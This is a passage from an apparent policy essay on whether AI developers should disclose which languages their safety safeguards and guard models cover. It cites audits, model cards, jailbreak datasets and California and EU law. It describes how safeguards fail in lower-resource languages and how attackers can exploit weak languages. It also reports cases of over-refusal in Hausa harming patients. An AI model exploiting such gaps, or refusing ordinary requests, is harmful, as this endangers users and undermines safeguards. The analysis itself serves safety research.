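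| PaLM 2 | 82.2% | 70.1% | 78.1% | 70.1% |

ChatGPT has the better average safety score, but PaLM 2 has the better score for the weakest language. Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the weakest score for this reason, which is a clear improvement on reporting the average alone. But a Japanese company that chose by the weakest score would have picked PaLM 2, which was less safe than ChatGPT in Japanese. A deployer therefore needs the score for its own language.

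### Fourteen languages, but not for the safeguard

A document can report results by language without testing the safeguard in any of them. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight guard models that label content according to a policy the deployer writes. The accompanying report, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gives scores in fourteen languages under the heading "Multilingual Performance".

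The scores come from the same translated general knowledge exam that OpenAI used for the original gpt-oss models. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger guard model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba, close to the scores of the model it was built from. OpenAI ran the exam in a chat setting, although it recommends against using the guard models for chat. It also warns twice that the scores don't "directly assess" how well the models do their intended job of classifying content under a policy.

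OpenAI tested that job but doesn't split the results by language. On an internal test with several policies at once, an input counted as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under every policy. The larger model got 46.3% of the inputs right, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode got 43.2%. On two public moderation tests, the guard's F1 scores were 82.9% and 79.3%. The report doesn't say which languages were in any of these tests.

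The exam results are still of some use as a warning. A guard model that understands Yoruba badly will probably classify it badly, so a score of 60.2% is a good reason to test the guard in Yoruba before relying on it. A high score is much less informative. Shan and Yang's work on SEALGuard showed that a model can process a language and still miss most of the harmful prompts in it, so a deployer shouldn't take a score of 85.3% in Spanish as evidence that the guard catches harmful content in Spanish.

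On the published evidence, OpenAI evaluated the model's knowledge in fourteen languages, but it does not report evaluating the guard in any language. OpenAI stated the limits of its test clearly in the paragraphs around the table, but someone compiling a list of multilingual safeguards could easily look only at the table and record fourteen evaluated languages.

### Caveats, lists and results

Developers have acknowledged the problem for years. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 said that the company had designed and tested its safety measures mainly in English. This general caveat is a fair warning, but it does not distinguish between other languages. "Mainly" could mean that OpenAI had tested French a little or not at all. Google avoids this ambiguity in the Gemma 3 card by using the word "only".

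Other developers name the languages. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company checks refusals with an internal set of harmful requests in several languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese. Each request is a single message, and a separate model decides whether Grok helped or refused. xAI reused the test from the card for Grok 4, an earlier model, so the two models are easier to compare.

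A deployer who knows which languages are in the test can ask for the results in those languages, but can't infer the results from the list. The Grok models that Zhang and colleagues tested were less safe in English than in lower-resource languages, yet someone who saw English first on xAI's list might well assume it was the safest choice.

The most informative documents include test results. According to Yong and colleagues, Meta's report on Llama 3 gives red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. They note that others later adapted the model to languages outside the eight, such as Indonesian. Meta's results can't show how those versions behave.

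Four kinds of document come out of this, with different consequences for a deployer working in Swahili:

| What the developer publishes about its safety tests | Examples | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about languages | Gemma 4 card; gpt-oss-safeguard report | Treat Swahili as untested |
| A general phrase | GPT-4 system card (mainly English); Gemini 3.1 Pro card ("multiple languages") | Treat Swahili as untested, and ask the developer |
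| The languages tested | Gemma 3 card (English only); Grok 4.20 card | Check for Swahili, then ask for the result |
| Results by language | Llama 3 report (eight languages) | Compare the Swahili result, if there is one, with a standard |

Amazon's and Microsoft's lists for their filters belong in the third row because they name languages without giving scores. Some documents are hard to place. The Gemini card reports a multilingual result but doesn't name the languages, so a deployer can't use it any more than the GPT-4 caveat. Gemma 3 ranks higher than Gemma 4 because its card lists a language, though only one. Gemma 4's card therefore tells readers less about language coverage, even if the testing behind it was better.

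Yong and colleagues' review of nearly 300 AI safety papers provides some support for treating silence as "untested". Just over half of the papers that studied only English didn't name the language they studied, whereas every paper that covered another language named it. Developers might not follow the same pattern, and the comparison with Gemini suggests that Gemma 4 could be an exception, but a deployer can't confirm that from the card.

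### How many developers report multilingual safety work?

Yong and colleagues also made the best-known count. They took the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, and kept the 24 that had a system report. Of these, 20 had wide multilingual support, but only 5 had reports that described both safety training and red-teaming in several languages. If all five were among the 20, as seems likely, the reports for three quarters of the widely multilingual models did not describe both.

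The count appears in a single sentence of the paper's introduction. Yong and colleagues don't list the 24 models, so nobody else can check the count, and they don't define "wide" support or say when they consulted the leaderboard. Their preprint came out on 29 May 2025, and the conference version that November has the same numbers, so the count describes spring 2025 or earlier. They left out models without a system report. Those models had no report in which to disclose anything, so the share among all top-ranked models would have been lower. Three of the five researchers worked at Cohere Labs, the research arm of a company that sells multilingual models, and they cite Cohere's own Command A as an example of good practice, though that is no reason to doubt the arithmetic.

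A newer count had a similar result. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (October 2026) audited 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 15 of them open-weight and 8 closed. Only four reported a multilingual safety evaluation: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Cohere's Command A and Tiny Aya.

The audit also recorded whether each release included results from any multilingual test, including tests of general ability. Eight of the 23 (about 35%) did not. The other 15 did, so at least 11 developers' releases came with some evidence of ability in other languages but none of safety in them. Gemma 3 is therefore typical, except that Google acknowledged this gap.

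Around 87% of releases reported no check for contamination, which happens when test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its scores. A model could do well on a public set of harmful prompts in Hausa partly because its training data included them.

The counts of 5 out of 24 in 2025 and 4 out of 23 in 2026 do not establish a decline, because the samples and criteria differ. One count was based on safety training and red-teaming, and the other on an evaluation. The result also depends on what an auditor accepts. Google's row on multilingual safety and xAI's multilingual refusal test are evaluations of a sort, yet neither company is among the four. The share is roughly a fifth in both counts, though a more lenient auditor might find a higher one.

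### What "evaluated in 14 languages" can mean

A developer may report a multilingual safety test and still have little evidence for a particular language. Onuoha and colleagues examined this problem in an August 2026 audit of 20 public safety datasets, covering 25 language slices (seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French). They compared each paper's claims with its methods section and, where possible, with the downloadable files.

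The audit describes a hypothetical dataset advertised as "14 languages, 20,000 examples", which would average about 1,400 examples per language. Somebody who needs only a lower-resource language might find a few hundred machine-translated prompts checked by one person, with no measure of whether a second person would have agreed. The audit found real examples of each weakness.

TukaBench is a set of jailbreak prompts for African languages. The paper describes 986 prompts in Hausa, but the public release has 300. People wrote the prompts in English, and native speakers corrected machine translations of them. If a model answered all 300 safely, that would just about support a claim that it answers safely at least 99% of the time overall. But if the prompts were spread evenly over ten kinds of harm, there would be only 30 for each, and 30 safe answers out of 30 are compatible with a failure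 rate of nearly 10%.

For UbuntuGuard, a dataset in ten African languages, one native speaker per language checked twenty translated samples. Its Hausa policy documents scored 66.4 for translation quality, below the minimum of 70, and the researchers released them anyway. The Hausa conversations in the same dataset scored 93.3, so the problem was with formal documents rather than Hausa in general. A third project, LSR, used only fourteen requests per language. It reported that models refused about 90% of them in English and 40% in Hausa, a gap that would be alarming in a larger test.

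Several datasets also share material. What appears to be the largest Swahili collection, with 101,014 labelled items, is a merger of three older ones. Some tweets appear in four of the audited datasets. A developer who tests a filter on two of these may report two independent results when much of the text is the same. Only 6 of the 25 slices came with a language-specific figure for how often people agreed on the labels.

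Self-harm is the worst gap. Swahili at least has RTP-LX, a set of about 1,100 prompts that includes self-harm and that translators adapted to the local culture. The clinic in Nairobi could start with that set. For Hausa, the audit found no such set, not even a machine-translated one.

One of the seven slices contains more than 22,000 Hausa tweets, but they are labelled for sentiment, not harm. The native Hausa datasets come mostly from Twitter, and their creators focused mainly on hate speech and insults. The audit includes larger collections with a self-harm category, but only in French or Swahili, and apparently nobody has made a Hausa version. Onuoha and colleagues argue that datasets follow the priorities of the researchers who build them. Swahili, for example, has original data on political misinformation because researchers built a dataset around an election, while French has only translated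 data in that category. A developer that wanted to test responses to suicidal messages in Hausa would therefore probably have to commission the prompts.

One person rated each slice of the audit, and although the team discussed difficult cases, nobody independently repeated the ratings. Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge that they criticise other datasets for the same omission. The lack of a second rating matters most for their judgments of whether a gap is "mild", "moderate" or "severe", which another reader might make differently, and less for the number of prompts in a download, which anyone can count. They have published their full audit sheet.

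The search also wasn't exhaustive, and the team thinks it probably missed some datasets in Hausa or Swahili. "No self-harm data in Hausa" therefore means none in the seven slices the team found. Native speakers did not check how the team matched each dataset's labels to the harm categories it used. The total is also slightly uncertain because it includes NaijaOffens, a Hausa dataset of 17,150 tweets that its creators announced but never released, although the team writes at one point that it dropped this dataset.

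Their initial claim that developers "routinely" cite multilingual safety benchmarks as evidence of safety also deserves some doubt. If only 4 of 23 releases report any multilingual safety evaluation, developers more often omit such results than exaggerate them. The audit also covers public datasets, whereas xAI's refusal test, for example, is internal. A developer may have thousands of carefully written Hausa prompts that no outsider has seen. It could show this by publishing how many there are, who wrote them and which harms they cover, without releasing the prompts.

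## The argument for disclosure and the objections to it

One developer tests its model's refusals in Hausa and another never tries. Both can publish the same model card, with no mention of Hausa. The case for making them say more runs roughly as follows:

1. Deployers rely on safeguards that they did not build.
2. They cannot infer a safeguard's coverage in another language from its results in English.
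3. The developer can find out more cheaply than each deployer can.
4. A deployer that knows about a gap can do something about it.
5. The benefits of disclosure exceed its costs.

If all five premises are true, developers should publish which safeguards cover which languages. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy primer from Cohere's research arm, calls this reporting "critical". Lucas and colleagues want regulators to require safety results broken down by language. Cohere would probably look good in such reports, so the premises need to be checked on their merits.

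### Who built the safeguards

According to *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026), organisations in the Global South often have little computing power or labelled data, so they use off-the-shelf models with safety filters that somebody else designed in English.

Deployers rely on the model developer's safeguards to different degrees. MediaTek trained its own guard model for Taiwanese Mandarin, and a large bank could do the same. But the bank would still depend on the foundation model's refusals unless it also retrained that model, which few deployers can do well. The premise that deployers rely on the developer is therefore strongest for refusals and for small deployers.

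### What English results leave out

*HerHealthEval* (2026) tested models on 540 matched messages about women's health in each of English, French and Arabic. Before fine-tuning, one model mislabelled as routine 71.8% of the English cases that needed a doctor and about 63% of the French and Arabic ones. After fine-tuning on multilingual data, the English rate was 71.1%, but the French and Arabic rates had both risen to 99.4%. A developer that checked only English would have seen a tiny improvement. The model's French and Arabic answers agreed 99.1% of the time because it called nearly everything routine, so agreement between languages does not prove safety.

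Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, ran a similar comparison by asking six models twelve questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for an actively harmful one. Five small models that can run offline averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. One of Google's Gemini models, accessed over the internet, averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. The researchers call the English safety claim "not false so much as inapplicable".

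Both studies measured whether health answers were correct, so they show a gap in capability rather than a failure to refuse. The Hausa study is also small, with only 128 answers, and its raters had no clinical training. Its second rater scored the small models at +0.18 in Hausa, still far below their English score. But for a health chatbot, wrong advice is at least as worrying as a missed refusal, and an English-only test would not have revealed the problem in either study.

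An objector can point out that models are sometimes only slightly less safe in other languages than in English, and sometimes safer, as the Grok models were. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) found that GPT-5.1 was 14.6 points less safe in Hausa than in English, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were 2.5 and 7.5 points safer. A general warning that models are less safe in Hausa would have been wrong for two of the three.

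This objection is a good argument against general warnings, but it makes results for particular models more valuable, because a deployer can't estimate a model's performance in other languages by applying a fixed adjustment to its English score. The objection does show that safeguards don't necessarily work badly in an untested language.

### Who can find out most cheaply

Suppose forty deployers want to know whether a model meets a 99% standard in Swahili for five kinds of harm. By the earlier arithmetic, the test takes about 1,500 prompts, and a fluent speaker who spends two minutes on each answer needs 50 hours. If each deployer ran the test, they would spend 2,000 hours in total. The developer could instead run it once in 50 hours and share the results with all of them. The Partnership on AI's guidance divides the work in much the same way.

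The saving is limited because each deployer still has to test its own product with its own filters and instructions. The developer may also have no Swahili speakers, while the clinic in Nairobi has many, so the clinic might be able to test that one language more cheaply. Qualified testers are even scarcer for specialised harms. Frontier Model Forum points out that tests on biological, chemical or cyber misuse need people with both native fluency and technical expertise, and there are few of them.

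Developers can hire native speakers to help test their models. Peppin and colleagues describe how Cohere paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino, to write harmful prompts and label each harm as global or local. Doing this for 140 languages would be much harder, and it would be unreasonable to expect a small developer to try.

A developer doesn't need any Hausa speakers to write "not tested in Hausa". Only the developer knows which tests it has run, and it can disclose the gap in one line of the model card. Medicine leaflets similarly state when nobody has established a drug's safety for children, so doctors know not to rely on the adult trials. A hospital that reads "not tested in Hausa" can stop looking for a result, run its own test, or split the cost of testing with other hospitals.

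The third premise is therefore only partly true if it is about running tests, but it is true for every developer and language if it is about knowing which tests exist.

### What a deployer can do with the answer

A clinic that learns its model is weak or untested in Swahili can add a filter that covers Swahili, switch the chatbot off in that language, have a nurse check the replies, or choose a different model. In the Hausa study, the raters judged none of the Gemini model's answers harmful.

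If no filter covers the language, the deployer can translate each message into English and use an English filter. Lucas and colleagues accept that this catches obvious violations but warn that it adds delay and cost and can lose the local meaning that makes a message harmful. Translation would be a poor way to catch the Taiwanese cash-machine scam, for example.

Many small deployers have no good option. The hospitals most likely to run a small model locally are those with unreliable internet, so telling them to use Gemini instead isn't much help. The best of the five local models, Gemma 2 9B, averaged only 0.67 in Hausa. Two of the five had extra medical training but did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size. Human review is also limited, since a nurse who can read forty conversations a day can't read four thousand.

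Even then, the deployer can decide not to launch, or to use the chatbot for appointments but not medical advice. Either choice is worthwhile if the model would otherwise give harmful answers. Oladimeji and colleagues put the share of harmful Hausa answers from the local models at 38% or 25%, depending on how they treated unintelligible replies to emergencies.

Disclosure risks moving responsibility to the organisation least able to carry it. A developer could publish "not tested in Hausa", continue to promote the model in Nigeria, and tell a hospital after an accident that it had been warned. The fourth premise therefore holds for deployers with money, staff or a choice of models, but only weakly for the rest.

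### A list of weak languages helps attackers

People who want harmful answers can also read model cards. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) warns that publishing vulnerabilities specific to AI models could be harmful. A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software can tell the company privately and publish after a set number of days, which gives the company a deadline to fix it. But some weaknesses in AI models persist despite extensive testing, so they could remain after the deadline.

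How much a list would help an attacker depends on what is in it:

| What the developer publishes | Value to a deployer | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The languages in which it tested each safeguard | Shows where the deployer has to run its own test | Low, because an untested language may be stronger than English |
| Failure rates by language and harm | Helps the deployer decide whether to launch | Moderate, because the rates point to the weakest combinations |
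| The prompts that succeeded and the answers they drew | Little beyond what the rates already give | High |

The objection that disclosure helps attackers applies mostly to publishing specific failures, rather than to publishing which languages are covered. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) makes a similar distinction with its own results. It publishes aggregate figures and limits access to the detailed evidence to affected companies and authorised reviewers. It also gives a second reason for keeping prompts private, which is that once they are public, nobody can easily show that a developer didn't train its model on them, and the test loses its value.

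Attackers also learn less from the middle row than deployers do. Lucas and colleagues stress that finding a weak language takes no special expertise, and researchers have published on the problem since 2023. An attacker needs only one success, but a deployer needs a reliable estimate of how often the safeguards fail, which takes hundreds of answers and someone who can read them. Secrecy therefore hurts deployers more than attackers. Microsoft and AWS already publish the languages their filters cover, presumably because their customers need to know.

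The objection that disclosure would help attackers has some force against publishing failure rates for each language. A developer's own figures would be more accurate and up to date than published research, and they would save an attacker from trying languages one by one on an account the developer might be watching.

The case for disclosure is stronger for some harms than for others. When a patient in Nairobi writes in Swahili that she wants to hurt herself, the safeguard exists to protect her. It can fail her without anyone trying to defeat it, and an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that it is weak in Swahili. Knowing where fraud safeguards are weak might help an attacker, but many ordinary users and deployers also need the warning.

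Secrecy is much easier to justify for tests on biological or cyber misuse, because the danger comes from the person making the request, a single success could do enormous damage, and a clinic has little use for the results. The test questions may also contain dangerous details. The Frontier Model Forum notes that translating them creates more chances for a leak, through translators, machine translation services and annotation platforms, and that export controls may limit who can see them. It adds that keeping such tests private is increasingly standard.

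A developer can still publish which languages it used in these tests. If safeguards are particularly weak in one language, it makes more sense to give that result to a government testing body than to publish it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported a similar division for risk models, with general findings going to a wide audience and sensitive details to trusted technical bodies.

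### Candid developers look worse than silent ones

Economists have an argument for expecting companies to disclose voluntarily. Suppose four developers' models give harmful answers to 2%, 6%, 12% and 28% of requests in Hausa. If none of the developers publishes its rate, buyers can only assume the average, 12%. The two best developers gain by publishing, and once they do, buyers assume an average of 20% for the other two. The developer at 12% then has a reason to publish too, because it would lose sales by staying silent. Buyers can then infer that the one remaining silent developer has the worst model.

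For voluntary disclosure to work, buyers have to treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Professional buyers may be more sceptical than laboratory players, but a hospital that buys a model every few years gets very little feedback.

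The argument also depends on every developer knowing its own result, and many have never tested in Hausa. If a developer that tested and failed stays silent, outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that never tested. Silence would be much more suspicious if developers that had not tested said so, which is another reason to value a "not tested" disclosure.

There is some evidence that the market doesn't reward better documents. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, and about three quarters had fields specific to safety. But a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms its documents contained, and the company that made the model was a better predictor.

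Counting terms is a crude way to measure candour, and downloads aren't purchases. If developers don't lose downloads by staying silent, they have little reason to take the trouble to disclose, but they may not lose many downloads by disclosing either.

Lawyers may give developers a reason not to disclose which languages their safeguards cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that, in cyber insurance, companies hide the findings of investigations because they could become evidence of negligence, and it expects the same with AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly suggests that developers may hold back test results that reveal weak safeguards. A developer can also choose never to test in a language such as Hausa, so that it has no results to hand over.

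Participants in the risk-modelling workshop proposed legal protection for companies that disclose. The protection would have to be narrow, because blanket immunity would reward a developer for publishing a gap and then ignoring it. A narrow rule could stop courts from treating the disclosure itself as an admission of fault, while leaving the developer liable for selling an unsafe product.

The incentive objection is therefore a serious argument against relying on voluntary disclosure but a weak one against disclosure itself, because requiring every developer to disclose would remove most of the disadvantage of being candid. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cites research that found that voluntary cybersecurity disclosures are often incomplete and that formal reporting rules can make them more specific. Whether any current law requires developers to disclose which languages their safeguards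 cover is a separate question.

### Developers may withdraw languages

A developer that has to report on 140 languages might decide to offer 20. It could do so in two ways, with very different effects.

The first is to shorten the list of supported languages and leave the model alone. The model would still answer in Hausa, as well or as badly as before, and people would continue to use it. Shortening the list protects nobody, but deployers would learn from it that the developer doesn't vouch for the model in Hausa. A developer could also shorten the list to avoid reporting on languages it knows people use, so any duty to report should cover the languages in which the model is used or marketed, not just those on the official list.

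The second way is to make the model refuse requests in Hausa, which would leave users much worse off. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) points out that most people don't speak English and that several defences against multilingual misuse already make models less useful in other languages. Lucas and colleagues argue that wrongful refusals can push people towards less regulated tools, which may protect them even less. Refusals can also be dangerous in themselves. Gemma 2 9B often refused to answer in Hausa, and Oladimeji and colleagues counted a refusal as harmful if the question described an emergency.

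Whether developers would withdraw a language depends largely on what a disclosure rule requires. If it required a passing score in every language, withdrawal would often be the cheapest way to comply. A rule that let developers report "not tested" would give them far less reason to withdraw, because they could keep offering a language such as Hausa at almost no extra cost.

Sometimes withdrawal would be the right decision. If a small model gives harmful answers to a quarter of medical questions in Hausa, its developer shouldn't promote it to Nigerian hospitals, and ending that use would be a benefit of disclosure.

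Given these objections, the fifth premise is true for some kinds of disclosure and false for others. A list of which safeguards the developer has tested in which languages costs little to produce and helps attackers very little, so the benefits probably outweigh the drawbacks for any widely used model. Publishing failure rates is harder to justify, because good tests are expensive and the results help attackers somewhat, but it seems worthwhile for common harms in languages with many users. The premise is false for publishing prompts that get past safeguards against biological misuse.

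### Two models for a hospital in Kano

A hospital in Kano, in northern Nigeria, is choosing between two models for a chatbot that will answer patients in Hausa. Both would protect its patients equally well, but the hospital cannot know this. The first model's card states that the developer has not tested its safeguards in Hausa, while the second model's card doesn't mention Hausa.

It would be easy to read the first card as a warning and the second as a clean record. What the hospital should infer from the second card depends on why developers stay silent. Suppose that, out of 100 silent developers, 80 never tested in Hausa, 15 tested and failed, and 5 tested and passed but didn't mention it. Suppose also that half of all untested models would pass. The chance that a silent developer's model is good enough is then

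$$P(\text{good enough} \mid \text{silent}) = 0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.5 = 45\%$$

For the first model it is 50%, so the candid developer's model is the slightly better choice. These numbers are made up, but silence is a worse sign than "not tested" whenever the silent developers that did test passed less often than an untested model would. That seems likely, because a developer with a good Hausa result has a strong reason to advertise it.

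This isn't certain, because Google may have tested Gemma 4 in many languages without naming them in the card. If 15 of the silent developers had passed and 5 had failed, the silent developer's model would be the better choice, at 55%. Either way the difference is small, and the hospital should treat both models as untested and ask the second developer directly.

Disclosure can put the first developer at a disadvantage. If the hospital's purchasing form asks for known limitations, the first developer has one to declare and the second can leave the box empty. The second gets the contract, although its model is no safer, and the first will probably leave the disclosure out of its next model card. If the hospital instead treats silence as "not tested", the first developer loses nothing by disclosing. But neither approach rewards either developer for making its model safer in Hausa.

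To reward that, the hospital has to ask for a result. Oladimeji and colleagues propose that nobody should rely on a model below the frontier for clinical guidance in a language unless someone has evaluated models of that class in that language. Under this rule, the hospital would reject both models for now, and the first developer to publish a good Hausa test would win the contract. But the proposal exempts frontier models based on results from only one of them. Since results for one model are weak evidence about another, the hospital would do better to apply the rule to every model it considers.

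### What users are owed

The arguments so far treat disclosure as a tool for deployers. A simpler argument is that people who use the same product should know if it protects some of them less than others. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* calls multilingual safety an issue of "fairness and participation", because the harm falls disproportionately on already marginalised communities. Lucas and colleagues likewise want regulators to recognise unequal safety as a fairness concern. The number of people affected strengthens the argument, since Javanese alone has about 83 million speakers.

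Unlike the five-premise argument, this one doesn't assume that anyone can fix the problem or switch to another model. Before confiding in a chatbot, a patient may reasonably want to know that nobody has tested its crisis response in her language, even if it is the only chatbot she has. The argument also applies when English is the weaker language, so English-speaking users of Grok had the same claim to be told.

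A line in an English model card doesn't reach a patient who reads only Hausa. If the duty to disclose is owed to users, the deployer has to tell them in the product, in their own language, which languages the safeguards cover, using information from the developer. Someone in distress might stop writing if a warning appeared in the middle of a conversation, so it would be better to show it at the start, next to a local helpline number.

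A sceptic could reply that fairness requires equal protection and that a notice of unequal protection is a poor substitute. That is correct, but it is a reason to do more than disclose. A company that can't yet protect its Hausa users equally can still tell them so rather than let them assume that it does.

### Can disclosure replace repair?

A developer can often reduce a gap in coverage instead of just reporting it. For the multilingual model Aya 101, Cohere's researchers used another model to generate safe refusals, machine-translated them into 101 languages and fine-tuned Aya on the result. Peppin and colleagues report that harmful answers to adversarial prompts fell by 78% to 89%, as judged by human experts, but that the general quality of the model's answers also fell.

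Lucas and colleagues cite the same figures in favour of building safety into pre-training. But Peppin and colleagues describe the method as fine-tuning, which comes after pre-training. If that is right, the result is evidence against Lucas and colleagues' claim that training after pre-training is structurally ineffective in lower-resource languages, and developers have less excuse for not fixing a gap in their safeguards.

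Repairs may also be partial. In *HerHealthEval*, a further round of training that corrected for risk cut the rate of dangerous errors in French and Arabic from 99.4% to about 56–57%. That is better than before any fine-tuning, but the model still labelled more than half of the patients who needed a doctor as routine. In all three languages, it also still failed to recognise when a message needed clarification. A developer that said only that it had fixed the French and Arabic problem would have misled its customers.

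Disclosure can help get safeguards repaired. Outside experts can use what a developer publishes about its safeguards to find weaknesses, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out, and a list with no test result for Hausa may persuade someone to pay for a test. But disclosure itself doesn't change the model's answers. If the clinic in Nairobi has no alternative to its model, reading that the model is weak in Swahili doesn't make its patients safer.

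Lucas and colleagues treat a statement in the model card as the fallback when a developer can't meet a safety threshold. That seems right for a language with few users, or for a gap nobody yet knows how to close. It is much harder to accept from a developer that advertises its model in Swahili, knows the model responds badly to suicidal messages in that language and has the means to improve it. Such a developer has a duty to its users to fix the problem, and until it does, it should tell deployers not to use the model for those conversations.

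## What laws and voluntary commitments require

Developers have a moral duty to warn users about weak safeguards, but their legal duties are much narrower. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish which languages those models support. In the European Union, model developers must document their models' limitations for the companies that build on them, and the largest online platforms must report on their moderation in each language. Several leading developers also made a voluntary commitment in February 2026 to improve their multilingual testing.

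| Instrument | Who has to comply | What it requires on languages | Audience and start | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | The languages the model supports | The public, since January 2026 | Not by language |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | The model's limitations, which can include weak languages | Companies that build on the model, since August 2025 | By implication |
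| EU Digital Services Act, Article 42 | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Moderation staff and accuracy, by official EU language | The public, since 2023 | Yes, for content moderation |
| New Delhi commitments | Companies that signed | Better evaluation across languages and cultures | Promised in February 2026 | Evaluation in general |

### What California means by "supported"

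California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Its rule on languages is in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new frontier model, or earlier. The report must include "the languages supported by the frontier model", the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer can put all this in a model card or system card, so that is the first place for a deployer to look.

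The twelve definitions in California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), do not include "supported" or "language".

Developers already use "supported" in different ways. A frontier developer with figures like those for Gemma 4 could list about 35 languages or 140, depending on whether it counted those that appear only in pre-training, and a reader would struggle to prove either list wrong. AWS uses the word for languages in which it has tested a filter, a stricter sense than either. "Supported" most naturally means that the developer offers the model for use in those languages. On that reading, a list of pre-training languages would be wrong. A total such as "over 140 languages" would also fall short, because the statute requires developers to name the languages.

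Suppose a developer writes "English, French, Hindi and Swahili" in its report. The model works well in all four languages, but the developer has tested its refusals only in English. The developer has still complied with the item on languages, and it could publish the same line if it had tested refusals thoroughly in all four. The clinic in Nairobi learns that the developer offers the model in Swahili, but not whether anyone has checked how the model answers a patient who says in Swahili that she wants to hurt herself.

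A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The section does not require it to break down those results by language. The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, covering only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. It therefore excludes suicidal messages, hate speech and bad medical advice in every language.

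The section also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announced that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, but had tested it only in English, a regulator could argue that the claim was misleading without that qualification. The law accepts as a defence that a statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but after several years of published research on language gaps, it would be harder to argue that an unqualified claim was reasonable. The prohibition doesn't cover exaggerated claims about how well a model handles crisis conversations in Swahili, though laws on misleading advertising might.

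A developer can redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it found that its safeguards against biological misuse were weak in one language, it could reasonably withhold the name of that language. It would have to describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than omitting the finding without notice, because readers would at least know that something was missing.

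### Which models and changes the California law misses

The threshold of $10^{26}$ operations excludes the models that looked most dangerous in the Hausa health study. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training as

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 9 billion parameters, such as Gemma 2 9B, would reach the threshold only after training on about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ tokens. That is nearly two quadrillion, far more text than developers use for models of this size. The law counts later fine-tuning too, but fine-tuning would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

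Google's size does not change this, because the reporting duty applies to each frontier model, not to everything a frontier developer releases. The hospital in Kano could therefore get a list of supported languages for a large model it reaches over the internet, but the law would not require one for the small models it can run when the connection fails.

California's legislature set the threshold deliberately, saying in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation might then be needed. By January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", a list that does not include "supported".

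Even for a model above the threshold, the published information can go out of date. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide what counts as substantial, which gives them considerable discretion. The wording concerns changes to the model, so if a company replaces the filter around the model with one that works in fewer languages, the section does not appear to require a new report. A change like the sudden weakening of Copilot's election block could therefore go unreported under this rule.

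The law carries civil penalties, but lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was pending, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. Bad publicity from breaking the law is probably a bigger worry, though listing some languages is so easy that few developers should need either incentive.

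SB 53 is a California law, and a report that satisfies it won't necessarily satisfy New York's RAISE Act. Developers covered by both laws have to check the RAISE Act's requirements separately.

### "Limitations" in the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems. The documentation must enable these companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

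A weak safeguard in one language is surely a limitation in the ordinary sense of the word. Llama 3.1 8B was far less safe in Latvian than in English, and a deployer in Riga who did not know that could hardly claim to understand the model's limitations. But this argument depends on what the general word "limitation" implies. A developer could reply that it had documented the model's main weaknesses and that nobody could expect it to test every safeguard in every language.

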